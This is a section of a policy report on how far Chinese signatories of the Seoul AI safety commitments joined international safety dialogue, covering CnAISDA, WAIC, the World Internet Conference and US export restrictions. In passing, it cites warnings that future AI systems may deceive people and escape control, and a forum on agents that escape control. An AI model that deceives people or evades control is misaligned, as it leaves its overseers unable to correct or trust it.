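### Paris and the launch of CnAISDA

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, academics and former officials spoke for China on safety. CnAISDA debuted there at a side event that Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance hosted with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. None of CnAISDA's eight founders is a company. They are Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and CCID.

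*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits the network's launch to a small group of people with government connections. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. They built the network mainly to represent China abroad, but its founding document also calls for companies, research institutions and governments to share more information on safety standards and technical research.

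Two signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Seoul Commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit, joining Zhipu. Publishing the safety frameworks promised in Seoul could have led to a real exchange of practice by showing foreign developers how these companies judge risk. But according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them by the autumn of 2025.

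### Scientists' statements and reports

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. Researchers from universities and AI developers contributed to the resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The physicist Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent people. Xue Lan attended from Tsinghua, but none of this shows that any of the Chinese signatories took part.

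*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its contributors Xu Jia, Shao Jing, Meng Ling Yu and Hu Xia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at CAICT. Both institutions helped found CnAISDA, but neither signed the Commitments. Agreeing on research priorities also falls short of doing the research together.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series led by prominent computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada, held a meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. In a statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", the participants warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. They called on frontier developers to give assurances of safety and asked for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify.

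Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed, listed the best-known signers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Yao, Xue, Fu and scientists from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The only founder of a Chinese AI company on the list is Zhu Yibo of StepFun, which has not signed the 2024 Commitments. An engineer from a signatory company may have signed without being listed, but Concordia AI would probably have mentioned the head of DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud if either had signed. In any case, the meeting ended the day before CAICT presented item seven.

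Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) reports more than 100 contributors from over 30 countries and international organisations, but these totals do not show whether company staff took part. Singer and colleagues name Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin as advisers to the 2025 edition and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as one of its writers. None of the three represented a signatory, though company employees can contribute less visibly by commenting on drafts.

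### The World AI Conferences

Many signatories go to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, though often to show products. China Daily (2025) listed seven of them as expected exhibitors in 2025: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, SenseTime and MiniMax.

Company staff are harder to find in the safety sessions. Concordia AI listed the notable participants in CnAISDA's 2025 plenary as Hinton, Yao, Bengio, the computer scientist David Patterson, Xue Lan and the heads of CAICT and CCID. People from industry also took part, but Concordia AI did not name their companies. It also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua. Industry representatives attended under the Chatham House rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so a signatory could have shared a good deal there without any public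 record of it.

The 2026 conference, from 17 to 20 July, was a large international event. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives a total of 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers. Two of its safety events came close to the subject of item seven:

- **CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue (18 July)** dealt with methods for evaluating frontier AI and the mutual recognition of safety standards. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and Xu Jia a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people attended, among them members of delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore and other countries. Some participants came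 from "enterprises", which the institute did not name. All the speakers it did name work at Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory.
- **Concordia AI's forum on frontier and agent safety (19 July)** covered risk monitoring and emergency plans for agents that escape control. 王 and 高 (2026), in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, reported that it brought together more than 20 experts, including senior practitioners from leading Chinese and foreign AI companies. They named neither the people nor the companies. The speakers in Concordia AI's own headline were Bengio, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan and the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill.

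Signatories may well have attended both events, but nobody has reported that they presented a test or a result at either. Zhipu said publicly at the conference that true security comes from openness and not from isolation, as quoted in Yicai Global's *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China’s AI Sector*. That is a position on open-source AI, and it gives foreign developers no information about how Zhipu assesses risk.

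### The World Internet Conference

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, names company staff in its work. Alibaba and Tencent were among its six initiators. The organisation's AI committee released a report on a global framework for AI safety on 8 November 2025, according to China Daily (2025). Zeng Yi led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

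The report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues lists 11 contributors from six signatories. In March 2026 the committee held a symposium in Beijing, with some participants online, to discuss a follow-up report on frontier risks. In its account of the meeting, the World Internet Conference (2026) mentioned six signatories, three of which had not contributed to the first report.

| Signatory | Contributors to the 2025 report | Symposium of March 2026 |
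|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Wang Xingguang, Zhang Rong | Joined the discussion |
| MiniMax | Peng Tao, Shen Juncheng | Joined the discussion |
| China Mobile | Lin Lin, Wu Shuyan | Joined the discussion |
| Tencent | Wang Mengyin, Wang Rong | Not mentioned |
| China Telecom | Liu Weichen, Wang Feng | Not mentioned |
| ZTE | Meng Wei | Not mentioned |
| Huawei | None | Joined the discussion |
| 360 | None | Pan Jianfeng, invited to give keynote remarks |
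| Qi An-Xin | None | Zhang Yong, invited to give keynote remarks |

Nine of the 22 signatories therefore took part in at least one of the two projects. This is the best evidence that the companies joined a global dialogue after July 2025. The dialogue included people from outside China. Contributors to the report included Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Vincent Müller of the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, and experts from the OECD and UNESCO joined the symposium. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Baidu and ByteDance did not contribute to the 2025 report.

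It is unclear how much the company staff contributed. The list combines members of the organisation and invited experts with people who supplied "contents or comments", so some may have done very little. The writing group came from Zeng's institutes, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference itself. The report is also about institutions, and proposes a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations. A company can comment on that without describing any tests of its own models.

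The symposium came closer to item seven, because the participants discussed how to identify and assess frontier risks. The organisers planned to release the follow-up report at their summit in Wuzhen in November 2026. *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (科技日报, Science and Technology Daily, 2026) does not include the report among the summit's results, but it does not list every document. The heads of leading technology firms discussed open source, artificial general intelligence and security at the summit.

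Alibaba's Fu Hongyu, who had co-written the article on regulation in *Science*, also spoke in Wuzhen. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reported Fu as saying that Alibaba was opening its whole set of AI tools, not just its models' weights, to developers around the world. On safety, Fu singled out the accuracy of AI-generated content and whether it fits human values. Access to models helps foreign researchers, but Fu's reported remarks included no method for assessing frontier risks.

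### Shared methods and joint research

Two institutions that did not sign the commitments used or developed testing methods across borders, a more substantial exchange than a conference panel. The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its frontier risk tests with Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to AI Frontiers. Singer and colleagues note that BAAI worked with Singapore on red-teaming.

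The nearest equivalents among the signatories are 01.AI's work on search agents and Ant Group's work on harmful vocabulary entries, both done with Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Both are joint research on identifying risks, and the 01.AI paper appeared after item seven. But the foreign partner in each was a university, and neither project involved two developers comparing how they test their models. Tsinghua also took part in both, so it is hard to tell who brought in the foreign researchers.

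Zhipu also answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey in July 2025. This is some evidence of international exchange, because the company described its practices to a foreign institute, even if it learned little in return.

There is no public record of a signatory running a joint safety evaluation with a foreign developer or a foreign government's safety institute. Companies may do such work under confidentiality agreements, so it could have happened without being disclosed.

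### CnAISDA's resources and the US Entity List

CnAISDA would be an obvious go-between for such a test because it is China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. But in the autumn of 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. The UK institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA can bring people together, as it did in July 2026 with three Tsinghua institutes among its co-hosts, but it has no engineers of its own. It depends on its members to carry out a test, and its founding members are not companies.

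The Entity List is a more serious barrier for some signatories. Organisations under US jurisdiction may not trade with a listed organisation or transfer technology to it without a licence. The US Commerce Department added BAAI in March 2025. It had already added at least seven signatories: Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in 2019, 360 in 2020, 4Paradigm in 2023 and Zhipu in January 2025.

The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, so an American researcher may sit on a panel with someone from Huawei, but closer collaboration is more difficult. AI Frontiers points out that the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and that a listing is sure to discourage people. For example, a laboratory that gives evaluation software to a listed company may be transferring technology. The restriction therefore affects shared methods and joint research most.

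American politics adds to the caution. Singer and colleagues describe proposed laws to restrict joint AI research and policymakers' fears that technical cooperation could improve China's dual-use capabilities, which have both civilian and military uses. By July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, the United States and China were retaliating against each other with cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models. The two governments opened a dialogue on AI in May 2026 and held further talks that autumn, but the companies were not responsible for these talks.

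These obstacles explain only part of the companies' record. The Entity List is an American measure, and Singapore and the UK have been more open to contact. Singapore worked with BAAI, and the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations. A listing also does not prevent a company from publishing its test methods. Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's questions six months after being listed.
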